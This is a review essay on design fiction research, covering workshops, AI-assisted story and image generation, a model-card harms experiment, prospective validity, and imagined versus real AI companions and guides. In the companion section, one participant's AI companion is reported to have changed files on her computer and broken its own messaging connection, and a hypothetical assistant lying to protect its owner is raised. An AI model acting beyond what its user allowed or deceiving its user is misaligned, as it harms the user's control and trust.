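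The researchers introduced AI in the second session, but none of the three stories is about it. Basoah's workshops with Black Americans, where AI was the subject, give a clearer idea of what designers may overlook. In one story, a woman's translation glasses can't make out another character's tone and accent, and that character storms off in frustration. A participant compared this with people failing to understand her own dialect. Basoah and colleagues had reminded participants of an earlier session about AI and language, so the subject didn't come up unprompted. But the story shows what the failure is like for the person the glasses can't understand, which an error rate would not.

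### Who chooses the topic

Farias and colleagues arrange participation in eight steps. Spectators, at the bottom, only look at finished work. On the next three steps, people react to a finished design (reflection), supply material for designers to use (inspiration), or give feedback that designers intend to build into unfinished work (generative reflection). On the next two, shared creativity and shared authorship, people help develop the ideas and make the objects. On the top two, initiative and ownership, they lead the project.

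Luria and Candy's experts supplied inspiration, as did the blind participants in Korea whose hopes the researchers turned into dialogues. People who wrote their own stories had a larger role, but researchers still made most of the other decisions.

| Study | Who chose the topic | Who wrote the fiction | Who judged or interpreted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luria and Candy | Researchers | Researchers, using experts' ideas | Participants responded, researchers found the themes |
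| Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues | Researchers | Researchers | Participants criticised it, researchers found the themes |
| Schneiders and colleagues | Researchers | Participants, from the researchers' opening | Invited experts judged feasibility |
| Harrington and Dillahunt | Researchers, with staff at the arts centre | Participants | Researchers |
| Basoah and colleagues | Researchers | Participants | Researchers, who invited participants to comment |

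The topic of an exercise can strongly shape the stories people write. Someone asked what Idy could do for an overworked designer is unlikely to suggest hiring another designer. In Chicago, participants asked what a better city would be like talked about housing costs and policing. When the next exercises asked for technologies, their stories turned to magnets and glasses. Gadgets don't make rent affordable, so asking for technologies probably led the group to leave one of its main concerns out of its fiction.

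Changing the participants is therefore worthwhile but not enough. Kendall's remark about the implant shows what a new participant can add even when researchers choose the clip. But it is still hard for new participants to say that the researchers have picked the wrong subject.

Handing every decision to participants would also have drawbacks. Five of the six Chicago participants had full-time jobs, and Brandon was looking after his siblings during the sessions. The researchers had to reschedule two sessions because participants didn't come. People this busy may be glad to spend two hours on a story but not want to plan a study or analyse transcripts.

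Participants can have power over a study without running it. Harrington and Dillahunt planned a social media campaign to publicise the group's ideas, but dropped it because the participants thought the ideas were too rough or too personal to share.

Researchers can also work with a community organisation, as Dillahunt, Lu and Velazquez did in *Eliciting Alternative Economic Futures with Working-Class Detroiters*. Velazquez belongs to Detroit Action rather than a university. The study was about the economy people would like to live in, so answers didn't have to involve a new device. An organisation can also reject a topic before researchers recruit anyone, which is hard for a teenager on a Zoom call to do. *Putting the "Black" in Black Mirror* describes a different kind of *Black Mirror* workshop, in which Black women and femmes pitched their own episodes instead of responding to existing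 ones.

No small group can speak for everyone who shares its background. All ten of Basoah's participants were between 18 and 34, and the team expects that older Black Americans might be more sceptical of AI. Treating ten people's stories as the Black American view of AI would repeat the mistake that Prado de O. Martins and Vieira de Oliveira described, but with these participants instead of designers.

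None of these teams gave the same fiction to designers and to people outside design, so they can't show how much the choice of participants changed the answers. Researchers could test this by giving the letter from Gates Middle School to roboticists, parents, teachers and children of Briar Joni's age, and asking each group to write the reply.

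## Stories and images generated by AI, and an experiment on what stories do

Researchers, students and residents of Chicago wrote nearly all the fictions described so far. Generative AI can now write part of a design fiction or draw the city where it takes place. This helps people who find writing or drawing difficult, but some of the result then comes from a model rather than from the person whose expectations researchers want to understand.

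### Chinese students and a "drunk" writing assistant

In *Dancing with the Unexpected and Beyond*, Wu, Yu and An (2022) asked students at Southeast University in Nanjing to write short design fictions about work in 2040. Twenty wrote with a Chinese version of GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's chatbots, and 25 wrote without it. Each group produced 25 stories, because a few people in the AI group wrote more than one.

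The workshop lasted three hours. Students began by choosing one of two settings. In one, people and AI systems compete ever harder for work without producing more. In the other, people earn money by selling data about their daily lives, even while they sleep. Students then wrote three versions of a goal for their main character. The AI group entered each version into GPT-2, followed by the words "Therefore, I", and received five continuations. They developed the character's actions from whatever they liked in these continuations, while the other group thought of the actions unaided. Finally, everyone picked one version and described its consequences for society.

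One student wrote about a character who sells her dreams for a living and wants sweeter ones. The student had expected to invent some kind of device. GPT-2 suggested learning English before bed and ringing more banks, but it also wrote, "Therefore, I collect dreams from others." In the finished story, the character talks to happy people every day to improve her dreams and comes to enjoy the conversations for their own sake.

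The amount of AI text varied widely across the 25 stories. GPT-2 produced 73.7% of the words in one story and 31.3% in another. In a third, the writer took only the word "teacher", about 1% of the text, and two stories used nothing from the model. These percentages are a poor measure of the model's influence. The dream story took its whole plot from one short sentence, and 14 of the 20 students used an AI suggestion to decide where their story should go.

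Five graduate students in design or literature rated the stories from 1 to 5. The AI group's stories scored lower on all five measures, including writing quality (2.91 against 3.51) and creativity (3.07 against 3.24). The writers mostly agreed that the AI had made their imagination richer (3.92 out of 5). They called its suggestions novel and unexpected but also illogical, and Wu and colleagues described the AI as a "drunk" but knowledgeable and entertaining assistant.

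The ratings don't prove that GPT-2 made the stories worse. The tool needed a Google account, so the AI group consisted of volunteers who already used a VPN to reach Google, while the other students were taking a technical writing course. The difference in creativity is also small, and the paper reports no significance tests for the ratings.

GPT-2 had learned from Chinese websites and novels, and it reproduced the worries in them. When a prompt mentioned competition at work or AI replacing people, the continuations also expressed anxiety. Students also said that extreme and dramatic suggestions attracted them most. A story full of anxiety about jobs may therefore reflect the student's own feelings, or the student may simply have picked the most exciting of five continuations.

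Wu and colleagues argued against making such a tool more coherent, because students might then quote it instead of thinking. Models have since become more coherent, and a student today could ask for a complete story about 2040 and find nothing to fix.

### A text editor that shows who wrote what

*Futuring Machines* (Tost, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) presents a text editor for writing about the future with a language model. The writer starts from an unfinished opening, as in story completion, then takes turns with the model. The editor shows the writer's words in blue and the model's in black. The team includes Britta Schulte, who wrote the earlier story about the sensor jacket.

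Writers can call on the model in 11 ways. "Wildcards" adds a crisis and ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Because of that...", for the writer to complete. "Push timeline" moves the story forward by 10, 100 or 1,000 years. "New perspective" can introduce an animal, a plant or an object as a character. "Question" generates three critical questions about the story, and the one the writer picks becomes one of the main character's thoughts.

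In a story about the phone assistant, a writer might pick the question of whether an assistant should lie to protect its owner's rest. The model would then have the owner stay awake wondering about this, and the writer might respond with a paragraph in which the owner switches the assistant off. The colours show only who typed each sentence, so that paragraph would appear in blue even though the worry behind it came from the model.

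Tost and colleagues want the model to be an "irritating partner" that pushes people beyond their usual views. They acknowledge it may reproduce stereotypes, and hope writers will notice them and argue with them in the story. They demonstrated the software but had not yet studied people using it, so it remains unclear whether writers would argue with a stereotype or just continue from it.

### Future cities drawn by AI

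Kubota, Maruya and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops*, used AI to generate images rather than text. In September 2025 they held two workshops at a science museum in Japan for 31 people, from primary school children to people over 60. Eight groups each spent half an hour imagining a future place, such as a park or a station, with digital signs (electronic displays in public spaces).

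Participants first wrote down their own ideas for about five minutes. A facilitator then showed them a picture of the place that the team had generated with AI in advance. After the group discussed it, the facilitator turned the discussion into a prompt for an image model, usually Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and showed the group the new picture. Each group did this two to four times and then presented its final picture to the others.

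The AI often added things nobody had asked for, and people treated them in different ways. One group noticed a drone and some digital butterflies. The facilitator said the AI seemed to have added the drone on its own, and a participant said they had never seen signs on drones before. The group was interested, but its final presentation was mainly about showing people less information and letting them choose when to see it.

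Another group proposed small holographic displays and adopted a detail the AI added when it drew them as partly transparent. A participant suggested that transparent displays could provide information without spoiling the look of the city, and the group included them in its final presentation. The participant's reason for wanting transparency is better evidence of what people in the group valued than the transparency itself, which came from the AI.

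Some people disliked a picture of their own ideas. One group had suggested putting displays on bridges, road surfaces and guardrails, and the AI combined them all in one city. One participant found the result "too artificial", another thought it looked like a place with a lot of crime, and a third would not want to go there. A fourth had changed their mind during the discussion and proposed that public signs might disappear, with each person seeing only the information they wanted. The picture was useful because it showed the effect of adopting every suggestion at once, which people had not considered when they proposed them one at a time.

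The generated images did not always include the changes participants asked for. One group of children pointed out that the road was too wide for its cars and asked for wider pavements and smaller vehicles. The final picture was brighter but showed neither change. In another group, a participant joked that a low-flying aircraft looked about to crash.

Ideas could also disappear without anyone rejecting them. Several members of one group wanted signs to help after disasters, for example by showing where to evacuate. The facilitator asked the AI to show information about missing people and relief supplies, but it drew mostly roads that doubled as signs, which had been one person's idea. That person became central to a long discussion about traffic lanes. Somebody else asked where the park had gone and, as far as the recording shows, did not speak again. In the final presentation, only the moderator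 mentioned disasters. Someone who saw only the last picture would think the group cared mainly about traffic.

Kubota and colleagues conclude that the groups developed the look and layout of their cities more than the purpose of the signs or the practical requirements for running them. Still pictures favour what people can see, so when one group imagined trees that play music, the AI could only draw musical notes. However, no group worked without AI pictures for comparison, and a human artist's sketches might have had a similar effect. The facilitators, all researchers on the project, also wrote the prompts and chose which pictures to show, so they too influenced which ideas were kept.

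Afterwards, participants rated from -3 to +3 how close the pictures were to the future they had imagined. The prepared pictures averaged 1.00 and the final ones 1.87. The AI may have come closer to people's ideas, but people's ideas may also have moved towards the pictures. The team asked only at the end, so it's unclear from the ratings which happened.

### The attribution problem

In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, Bhat, Shah and colleagues (2026) call this difficulty the attribution problem. When a participant and a generative system both contribute to a design, researchers can't easily tell which parts express what the participant wanted. In their study, fourteen people redesigned Google's and Apple's health apps with Figma Make, which turns written descriptions into working interfaces. The participants' charts differed widely, but most of their conversational assistants were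 ordinary chat windows. Participants also often kept or adapted features that the tool had introduced.

The chat windows may have appeared because people like them, or because Figma Make produces one whenever somebody asks for an assistant. Bhat and colleagues had participants think aloud as they wrote prompts and judged the results, which can help separate the two explanations. Someone who describes a chat window before seeing one probably wanted it, while someone who mentions it only after it appears may simply not have objected to it.

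Researchers have always influenced the fictions they study, for instance by writing the opening of a story for participants to finish. Each opening is fixed, and the researchers can publish it. An AI model, however, adds something different for each participant, often halfway through, and people may later remember its suggestion as their own.

One of the museum participants wondered how much of the pictures came from human tendencies and how much from the AI's. Researchers could find out by having the same model generate a hundred pictures from only the basic task, such as "a future park with digital signs". If 80 of them contained drones, a drone in a group's picture would be almost no evidence about what the group imagined. If none contained evacuation notices, and a group kept asking for them over three rounds, the notices would clearly be the group's idea. Kubota's team prepared pictures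 without input from participants, but it made only one or two for each kind of place, and it used ChatGPT, whereas facilitators later used mostly Gemini.

It also helps to collect people's ideas before they see anything from the model, so that its output can't influence those ideas. People filled in the museum worksheets before they saw the pictures, and Houde's team used the same order with its engineers.

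### A comparison of people with and without stories

The attribution problem is less severe if AI writes the story and participants only read it before giving their own answers. Zhao and colleagues tested this arrangement in an October 2025 experiment. Unlike most design fiction studies, the experiment included a group that did the same task without any fiction.

Each of the 45 participants had to complete part of a model card, a document that describes what an AI system is for, how well it works and where it may fail. The card was for an AI health product. Participants had to describe at least two good and two bad uses of the product, including who used it, what information it received, what it did and what happened as a result. They also suggested remedies for the bad uses. Most participants worked or studied in computing and related fields, and all had to have some interest or coursework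 in model cards and AI ethics.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of 15. All three began with a tutorial of about 15 minutes, with examples of benefits and harms. The control group then completed the form without reading any stories. The story-only group first read two short stories about the same product, one with a good outcome and one with a bad one. The discussion group spent about 15 minutes in a chat room where a moderator and two experts, all simulated by GPT-4o mini, discussed stories like these. Participants could reply, ask questions or use prompts such as "What could go wrong?"

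The people in the two story groups each read about one of three products. The first inferred emotions from a video of someone's face, the second monitored sounds in the homes of older people with dementia, and the third estimated carbohydrates from photos of meals. To produce each story, a language model first listed the product's users, benefits and possible failures, then acted out a scene between the characters, including their private thoughts, and condensed the scene to about five sentences.

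In an example from the paper, a therapist uses MoodCapture, the face-reading product, before an online session with a student called Jordan. Jordan has learned to hide distress behind a smile, and the software reports a low risk of depression, so the therapist doesn't ask about suicide and gives advice on managing time.

Two annotators sorted the harms that participants described into types.

| Type of harm | Control | Story only | Discussion |
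|---|---|---|---|
| Worse health or well-being | 20 | 18 | 11 |
| Loss of a service or benefit | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Privacy violations | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Loss of agency or control | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss of opportunity | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Stereotyping | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Alienation | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Ten other types together | 0 | 7 | 22 |
| **Total harms** | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| **Types mentioned** | 7 | 10 | 17 |

Participants in all three groups described between four and five harms each on average, so the groups differed much more in the variety of harms than in the number. The paper's abstract says that people without stories focused on privacy and well-being, which made up 79.1% of their answers. That figure also includes a third type, loss of a service or benefit. Privacy and well-being alone account for about 55%. The abstract also says that story readers covered all 17 types, but only the discussion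 group did so. The 17 are the types that at least one participant mentioned, out of 21 on the paper's full list.

### Measuring variety with entropy

Counting types is a crude measure of variety, because a type mentioned only once counts as much as a type that everyone mentioned. Zhao and colleagues used Shannon entropy, which also depends on how evenly the answers are spread across the types.

Entropy, measured in bits, is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions a good guesser needs to identify the type of a harm drawn at random from a group's answers. If every harm concerns privacy, the guesser needs no questions, and the entropy is 0. Two equally common types require one question, four require two, and eight require three. If some types are much more common than others, the guesser asks about those first and needs fewer questions on average.

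To calculate it, take each type's share of the answers, *p*, multiply it by log₂(1/*p*), and add up the results:

*H* = Σ *p* × log₂(1/*p*)

In the control group, 20 of the 62 harms concerned health or well-being, so *p* is 0.323. The logarithm is 1.632, and multiplying the two gives 0.527 bits. The other six types, in the order of the table, contribute 0.495, 0.485, 0.355, 0.211, 0.160 and 0.096. The total is 2.329 bits.

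The control group's entropy of 2.329 means its answers were about as varied as if it had mentioned five types equally often, since 2 to the power of 2.329 is about 5.0.

| Group | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally common types |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.329 | 5.0 |
| Story only | 2.927 | 7.6 |
| Discussion | 3.701 | 13.0 |

Measuring entropy in bits makes the differences look smaller than they are. The discussion group's entropy was about 1.6 times the control group's, but its effective number of answer types was 2.6 times as large.

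The benefits participants described followed the same pattern, with the equivalent of 5.3, 9.5 and 14.6 equally common types. The stories therefore didn't only make people look for problems, probably because each reader had seen both a good and a bad outcome.

### Other explanations for the difference

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the control and discussion groups, although the paper's own test is unconvincing. It reports a *t* value of about 686, which is far too large for a study of 45 people. The researchers seem to have resampled the answers thousands of times and treated each resample as new evidence, which can make almost any difference look significant. By a standard approximation, the discussion group's entropy is about eight standard errors above the control group's, and the story-only group's is about three and a half above it. These figures are too high because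 the approximation treats each harm as independent, and the harms that one person describes are likely to be similar.

The sorting of harms into types is less reliable, as the annotators agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.44. Some disagreement is understandable because the types overlap. For example, one participant warned that an AI might give "wrong results" for African users, which could count as a loss of service, stereotyping or the erasure of a social group. Random disagreements would affect all three groups and wouldn't create a large difference between them. But annotators who knew which answers came from the story groups might have looked harder for unusual harms there, and the paper doesn't say whether they knew. Seven types appeared only in the discussion group and accounted for just 15 harms in total, so a few different decisions could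 have changed how many types the discussion group covered.

Participants may also have repeated harms from the stories. The instructions for generating scenarios asked the model for stereotyped predictions, neglect of people's cultural background, privacy violations and misuse. Participants later said the stories had drawn their attention to "the lack of cultural context" and "masking of feelings". Both are central to the scenario behind Jordan's story, where the student hides distress because of cultural stigma around mental illness. Learning about a harm from a story is useful, especially for a designer who would have missed it, but it isn't the same as imagining one. Zhao and colleagues could check for repetition by removing every harm a participant had seen in the material and recalculating the entropy.

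The researchers also repeated the study with 150 participants simulated by a language model and found the same order (1.841, 2.208 and 3.159 bits). They regard this as preliminary support for their conclusion, but the result fits the repetition explanation at least as well. The simulated discussion group listed 34 cultural harms after reading a debate that covered cultural bias, while the other two simulated groups listed none. A model can produce this result by reusing what is in its prompt.

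Some of the effect may have come from parts of the procedure other than the stories. Both story groups saw about five extra slides on using stories to think about harms and benefits. The discussion group also had an extra 15 minutes and could use prompts about what might go wrong. Since both groups had stories, the increase from 7.6 to 13.0 types reflects the discussion, the prompts and the added time. A fourth group could have had the same discussion without stories, and a fifth could have read a plain list of the harms in the stories. If the list had worked as well as the stories, there would be little reason to write fiction for this purpose.

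A more varied list of harms is also not necessarily more accurate. Participants in the story groups mentioned recruitment software biased against women and deepfakes that put people in sexual images without their consent. Both are real harms, but neither has much to do with an app that estimates carbohydrates from a photo. Including such remote dangers can give a list higher entropy than concentrating on the most serious risks. The control group concentrated on bad health outcomes, failures of service and privacy, which may have been sensible for a health product.

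Zhao and colleagues defend their choice by saying that breadth matters early in a design, when people can still discover problems they had overlooked. They don't claim that all the harms are equally plausible. This makes sense for brainstorming, but a team with time to fix only three problems has to know which ones matter. Doctors and patients could rate how likely and how serious each harm is, without knowing which group it came from. If the additional harms scored as highly as the control group's, the procedure would have helped people find more real risks, not just more kinds of risk.

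## Whether reactions to a fiction say anything about the future

Zhao's team could count the harms that people listed after reading a story about a health product, but could not tell how many of those harms will occur. Many design researchers would not call this a defect, because a design fiction isn't meant as a forecast. Other researchers care about prospective validity, which is how well reactions to an imagined technology match what people will do if it arrives. A regulator writing rules for AI phone assistants would use the same interviews very differently depending on which group is right.

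### Evidence about the present

*Unpacking Cultural Perceptions of Future Elder Care through Design Fiction* (2022) describes design fiction as a research tool for asking better questions rather than providing technological solutions. On this view, if a participant is annoyed that the phone assistant accepted the sister's invitation, the researcher learns that this person thinks people should accept invitations themselves. The researcher learns this even if nobody ever sells such an assistant.

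According to *Triangulating on Possible Futures* (Salovaara and Vahvelainen, 2025), some futures researchers think nobody can validate a finding about the future, even in principle, because there is nothing yet to check it against. They ask instead whether a study is credible.

Few teams limit their conclusions to what people think now, however. Kiro's designers, for example, used people's reactions to recommend what future companions should be like. Such advice implicitly predicts that people will still want the same things once they can buy the product.

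### Science fiction science

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) argue in their Nature article *The Science Fiction Science Method* that researchers should make such predictions openly and base them on experiments. They start from the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to change while it is new, when people know least about its effects. If psychologists had simulated social media before it existed, they might have seen participants comparing themselves with people who seemed better off, and regulators could have acted sooner. Rahwan and his colleagues take their aim from the novelist Frederik Pohl, who wrote that good science fiction should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam".

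In their method, researchers simulate a technology that does not exist yet, assign people to versions that differ in controlled ways, and measure what they think and do. With the phone assistant, the assistant might announce to only half the callers that it is an AI. Researchers would record how many callers hung up and how much the rest told the assistant. Most design fiction teams would instead play everyone the same version and ask them to talk about it. The experiment could show how much difference the announcement made, while the conversation might reveal a reason for hanging up that nobody had thought to measure.

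The authors' main example is their own research on self-driving cars, first published in 2016. They asked participants what a car should do in an unavoidable crash where it can spare only some people. As citizens, participants wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as customers they wanted cars that put passengers first. They were also shown possible regulations and asked whether they would support the government that introduced them and buy the cars.

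The first studies of how people think self-driving cars should act in a crash used written descriptions. The Moral Machine, a later online experiment, showed people pictures of two outcomes and had them choose one. It varied several features of the crash at once. This technique, called conjoint design, lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. The experiment collected over 40 million decisions from around the world and found differences between cultures. More recent studies used virtual reality to put participants inside the car.

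Rahwan and colleagues credit this research with informing policy recommendations and legislation. This is evidence that the research had influence, but not that it accurately predicts what people will do. When they wrote the article, nobody could buy a fully autonomous car, so they couldn't compare people's answers with later purchases. Forty million decisions give a precise estimate of which picture people choose, but a larger sample doesn't show whether those choices predict what people will buy. Rahwan and colleagues also warn that numbers from such experiments can give policymakers a false sense of precision.

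The article's other main example comes closer to measuring behaviour. Researchers had people play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly decide whether to cooperate or exploit each other. People cooperated less with a benevolent machine than with another person, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. AI agents now handle customer service for many organisations, so researchers could check whether customers treat them the same way. The article describes the old experiments as newly relevant but reports no such check.

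### Three threats to prospective validity

Participants may not behave as real users would. People often mispredict how they will feel even in familiar situations, and an unfamiliar technology makes prediction harder. Someone who is sure they would hate an assistant that answers in their own voice might stop noticing the voice after a week.

Researchers may also imagine the wrong technology. About 20 years ago, surveys asked people how comfortable they would be using nanotechnology to improve their mental abilities. Nanotechnology developed in other directions, so the answers concern a choice people never had to make.

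Even if the technology turns out as expected, society may change before it arrives. The COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots, and changes in religious belief can alter attitudes to assisted reproduction. The Korean dialogues about a blind museum visitor carry the opposite risk, because they assume society will be kinder by the time the AI guide exists, and it may not be.

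### More realistic simulations and safer topics

Rahwan and colleagues recommend making the simulation more realistic to help participants react as future users would. A written description is easy to produce, but participants fill its gaps, sometimes with science fiction they know. Mock apps are more concrete, and researchers have tried one that presented its recommendations as coming from an AI master chocolatier. Researchers have also used virtual reality, had hidden people play chatbots and robot bosses, and built habitats where volunteers live as if on Mars. Participants can also respond within the simulation, for example by pressing a button in the app, so that a questionnaire doesn't interrupt the imagined future.

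This advice conflicts with how many design fiction teams work. Rahwan and colleagues regard what participants add to a description as "unwanted variation" and tell experimenters to supply as much context as possible. Noortman's team, who made the dementia-care panel HawkEye, wanted participants to fill gaps because their additions show what they expect. Each approach suits its purpose. If half the callers imagine that the phone assistant belongs to a bank, an experimenter can no longer tell what effect the announcement had, but an interviewer has learned that people associate such assistants with banks.

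Realism can also make prediction harder. Each detail researchers add is one they may get wrong, so a richer simulation can make participants' reactions more natural but the imagined technology less accurate. It can also lead participants to do what the setting seems to call for, as the caravan's visitors in Liverpool may have done when they all agreed to share their data. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge this danger and leave open when an elaborate simulation is worth the effort.

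A better simulation doesn't help with unexpected changes in technology or society, so the authors advise choosing topics that involve less guesswork. The technology should be not far off, ideally at level 4 or above on NASA's readiness scale, which runs from basic principles at level 1 to a system proven in use at level 9. Level 4 means a small-scale prototype. The effects should be moderate and appear quickly enough to measure in an experiment. For instance, researchers could study whether people accept parents choosing an embryo's traits, but not how stigma against the rejected traits would grow over decades. For AI, they suggest narrow uses such as medical triage instead of the transformation of civilisation.

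These limits make the predictions safer but less useful. By the time a prototype works, its makers have settled some of the choices that early research was supposed to inform. People may also most need warnings about slow effects. Several Korean participants feared that relying on AI would gradually weaken their abilities, and an afternoon's experiment could not test whether it would.

### Studying two futures instead of one

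As a different response to uncertainty, Salovaara and Vahvelainen propose staging two imagined futures that differ in carefully chosen ways. Most HCI studies present only one, so researchers can't tell which reactions depend on its details. With two, reactions that appear in both are more likely to hold in other futures, while those that appear in only one show what is distinctive about it. Social scientists call this kind of cross-checking triangulation.

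To try the idea, researchers recruited 13 people with a background in business or economics, with an average age of 25.5. Participants imagined that they were freelancers 5 to 10 years in the future, working for one investment company in the morning and another in the afternoon. At each company they read 18 news articles and judged whether each was good, neutral or bad for a company's share price. An AI gave its judgement with a short explanation. The researchers had prepared all the AI's answers beforehand and made three of the 18 wrong on purpose.

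One company's system supported the worker. It gave its opinion only on request, offered space for private notes and compared the worker's judgements with those of colleagues. The other company used the worker to train its AI, whose opinion was always visible. Workers earned points for explaining why they disagreed with it. According to the introduction, this company would need people only until it had eliminated the AI's mistakes. The researchers varied which system came first. After each session, participants completed a questionnaire and a short interview, and at the end they compared the two jobs.

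| Measure | System that supports the worker | System that learns from the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to using it (1 to 7) | 5.52 | 4.79 |
| Fit with preferred way of working (1 to 7) | 5.03 | 4.56 |
| Importance of the task (1 to 7) | 4.13 | 4.03 |
| Agreement with the AI's sensible judgements | 69% | 75% |
| Agreement with the AI's wrong judgements | 56% | 59% |
| Participants who felt a high level of control | 9 | 4 |

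Only the differences in attitude and control were statistically significant, and the evidence on control is weaker than reported. The paper gives a 3% probability of a difference this large if the two systems had the same effect. That figure seems to come from an approximation that is unreliable for 13 people, and an exact calculation gives at least 6%.

In both futures, 12 of the 13 participants saw working with the AI as an opportunity rather than a threat. Participants also liked the idea of AI help and tried to keep the AI from biasing their judgement. Salovaara and Vahvelainen treat these shared reactions as the more broadly plausible findings. Other reactions differed between the two futures. People used the supportive system for a second opinion and thought about improving their skills. With the other system, they enjoyed collecting points, used the AI's explanations as summaries of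 the articles, and liked the thought that their corrections might help many people. If the researchers had staged only the supportive future, they might have concluded that AI at work makes people think about learning.

However, a reaction can appear in both futures for reasons unrelated to the future. The same young business enthusiasts did the same task on nearly the same screen in both, and older analysts with mortgages might have felt threatened in both. Replacement by AI also appeared only in the introduction, since no participant lost the job they held for the afternoon. Salovaara and Vahvelainen accept that an overlap may sometimes be an irrelevant coincidence. The method guards against relying on one wrong technology or one wrong society, but participants who are bad at imagining themselves as users will be bad at it in both futures.

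The paper also suggests two other designs. Researchers can combine conflicting trends in a single future, such as companies collecting more personal data while citizens find it easier to create several digital identities. They can also place the same technology in different settings. A team studying the phone assistant could give callers AI assistants too, so that the sister's assistant negotiates Sunday lunch with the owner's, or could move the assistant from a family home to a doctor's surgery. Variants of one fiction cost much less to make than separate fictions, especially if the fiction is a recording or a page of text.

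### What makes a design fiction good

*Experiencing Utopia. A Positive Approach to Design Fiction* (2021) lists a shortage of defined evaluation methods among the common criticisms of design fiction. Baumer, Blythe and Tanenbaum argue in *Evaluating Design Fiction* (2020) that no single standard would work, because people use design fiction to produce different kinds of knowledge. They illustrate this with five invented reviews of an imaginary paper. One reviewer calls its design fictions preposterous or half-baked and wants to reject it. Another objects that the fictions have no characters or plot, and a third wants prototypes. The fourth asks for the exact wording of the prompts given to participants, and the last loves the paper but wants guidance on what to build.

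Reviewers from different traditions judge a fiction by different standards. A literary critic can ask whether a story explores the consequences of its technology, and shouldn't expect it to predict anything. A reader who treats it as a thought experiment can ask which beliefs it exposes. When researchers show a fiction to participants, Baumer and colleagues say that its quality matters less than what the researchers learn from the responses about participants' hopes, fears, values and confusions. A clumsy or deliberately broken design can work well if people's objections to it are informative.

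The same applies to fictions that participants write. Wu and colleagues had raters score students' stories on criteria from both design fiction and creative writing, which was reasonable for judging a writing tool. But researchers might learn more about a student's worries from a badly written story about selling one's dreams than from a polished one.

Baumer and colleagues' approach also limits what researchers can claim. A team that presents its fiction as a way to start a discussion can't then use that discussion to forecast demand, because nobody has judged the study by the standards for forecasting. The main purposes the paper describes don't include prediction, so someone with Rahwan's aims would have to add it and accept the harder test of whether the prediction comes true.

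In *A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes for Ethical Reflection on Technologies*, Mauri, Bozzon and Colombo (2026) looked at what different fictions tend to produce. They analysed 32 case studies from 2014 to 2024 that used imagined futures to discuss ethics, including Luria and Candy's letters. They divided the process into five stages: exploring the subject, generating the fiction, interacting with it, reflecting on it and analysing the results. Generating the fiction was the only stage common to all 32.

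Studies that used objects mostly identified risks, such as bias or loss of privacy. Those that used scenarios more often identified broader consequences, good and bad, or people's values. Mauri and colleagues suggest that an object directs attention to one concrete interaction, while a story can follow several people through a series of events. They also found that participants who made the fiction usually identified the ethical issues themselves during the session, whereas researchers who made it tended to extract the issues from transcripts afterwards.

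These patterns can help a team choose a format, but they don't show that the format causes the result. A team already worried about surveillance may be more likely to build a surveillance device. The review also covers only published, cited studies, which it describes as having succeeded in starting ethical discussions. Without failures to compare them with, it can't show what makes a fiction succeed. Mauri and colleagues don't claim to identify the best process, and they ask researchers to report their procedures more fully because many of the 32 papers described them only briefly.

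### Imagined companions and the ones people built

Some imagined technologies now have real counterparts. Kiro, the fictional car companion from 2022, was supposed to remember past conversations and have its own life story. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) studied AI companions with similar features. They examined the code of 12 open-source projects and interviewed ten women, aged 19 to 37, who had built or modified their own companions. Nine considered the AI a romantic partner, and the relationships had lasted from three months to two years.

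The women's companions ran on general-purpose AI models, to which the women had added features such as long-term memory, tools and timers that wake the model when nobody is talking to it. One of the open-source companions, pulse, wakes regularly and can explore, create something, contact the user or rest. Even if it rests, the software saves a note about the interval for the model to read later, so the companion can tell its user about a quiet afternoon.

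Kiro's online readers had wondered what kind of being it was. Knowing how the technology worked did not settle this question for the women. One had mentioned in passing to her companion that she regretted not attending a particular school. When a timer next woke the companion, it looked at the school's website, and she was moved. "Waking him up was programmed," she explained, but she felt that he had decided what to do next. A reader of a product page could hardly have predicted this reaction, because it depended on what she had told the companion earlier.

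Both groups wanted control, but for different reasons. Kiro's focus group worried about spying, manipulation and the motives of an unknown manufacturer. The women mostly described limiting what the AI could do. One let it only read files after it had changed some on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. Another had it ask before ordering takeaway. Kiro only talked, so its focus group had little reason to worry that an assistant might break things or spend money.

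The closest match on privacy comes from another fiction. Listeners to the CANVAS recordings sometimes wanted an impersonal screen reader instead of a personable assistant, partly for privacy reasons. One of Feng and colleagues' participants said that a camera whose images never left her equipment would still bother her, because she wanted to look her best in front of her partner. General worries about data appear in almost every study of AI, so finding them in both studies means little. More strikingly, participants in both brought up the discomfort of being observed by something that behaves like a person.

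On other points, the fiction was a poor guide to these users. Kiro's focus group thought a companion might suit people with few contacts, and Kiro's designers advised against imitating human conversation more closely. One of the women considered an independent personality, even a simulated one, the core of an AI partner. Another deleted much of the text that defined her companion's behaviour after it objected that the instructions were too controlling. A third created a file for her companion's own wishes. The hostile reader who asked whether Kiro would worship its owner may have anticipated these women better than Kiro's admirers did, since the women also wanted something other than constant approval.

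### Imagined guides and live video chat

Something partly like the museum guide in the Korean dialogues existed by the end of 2024, when OpenAI let people show ChatGPT live video and talk with it about the video. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, tested it with eight people, six blind and two with low vision. In two-hour sessions, with two researchers present for safety, participants tried it on nine tasks, such as comparing spice bottles, finding an umbrella in a room and describing their location to a driver.

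ChatGPT did well when the relevant object was in view and still. It correctly picked the chocolate bar with the most cocoa, and it told someone how to tilt a package to reduce glare. But its directions were mostly wrong or vague. It told one participant that there was a staircase behind her when there was none. This fits the fear of several Korean participants that a small mistake in the street could be fatal. Participants in the American study responded by relying on their canes, hearing and existing skills, and using the AI as a supplement.

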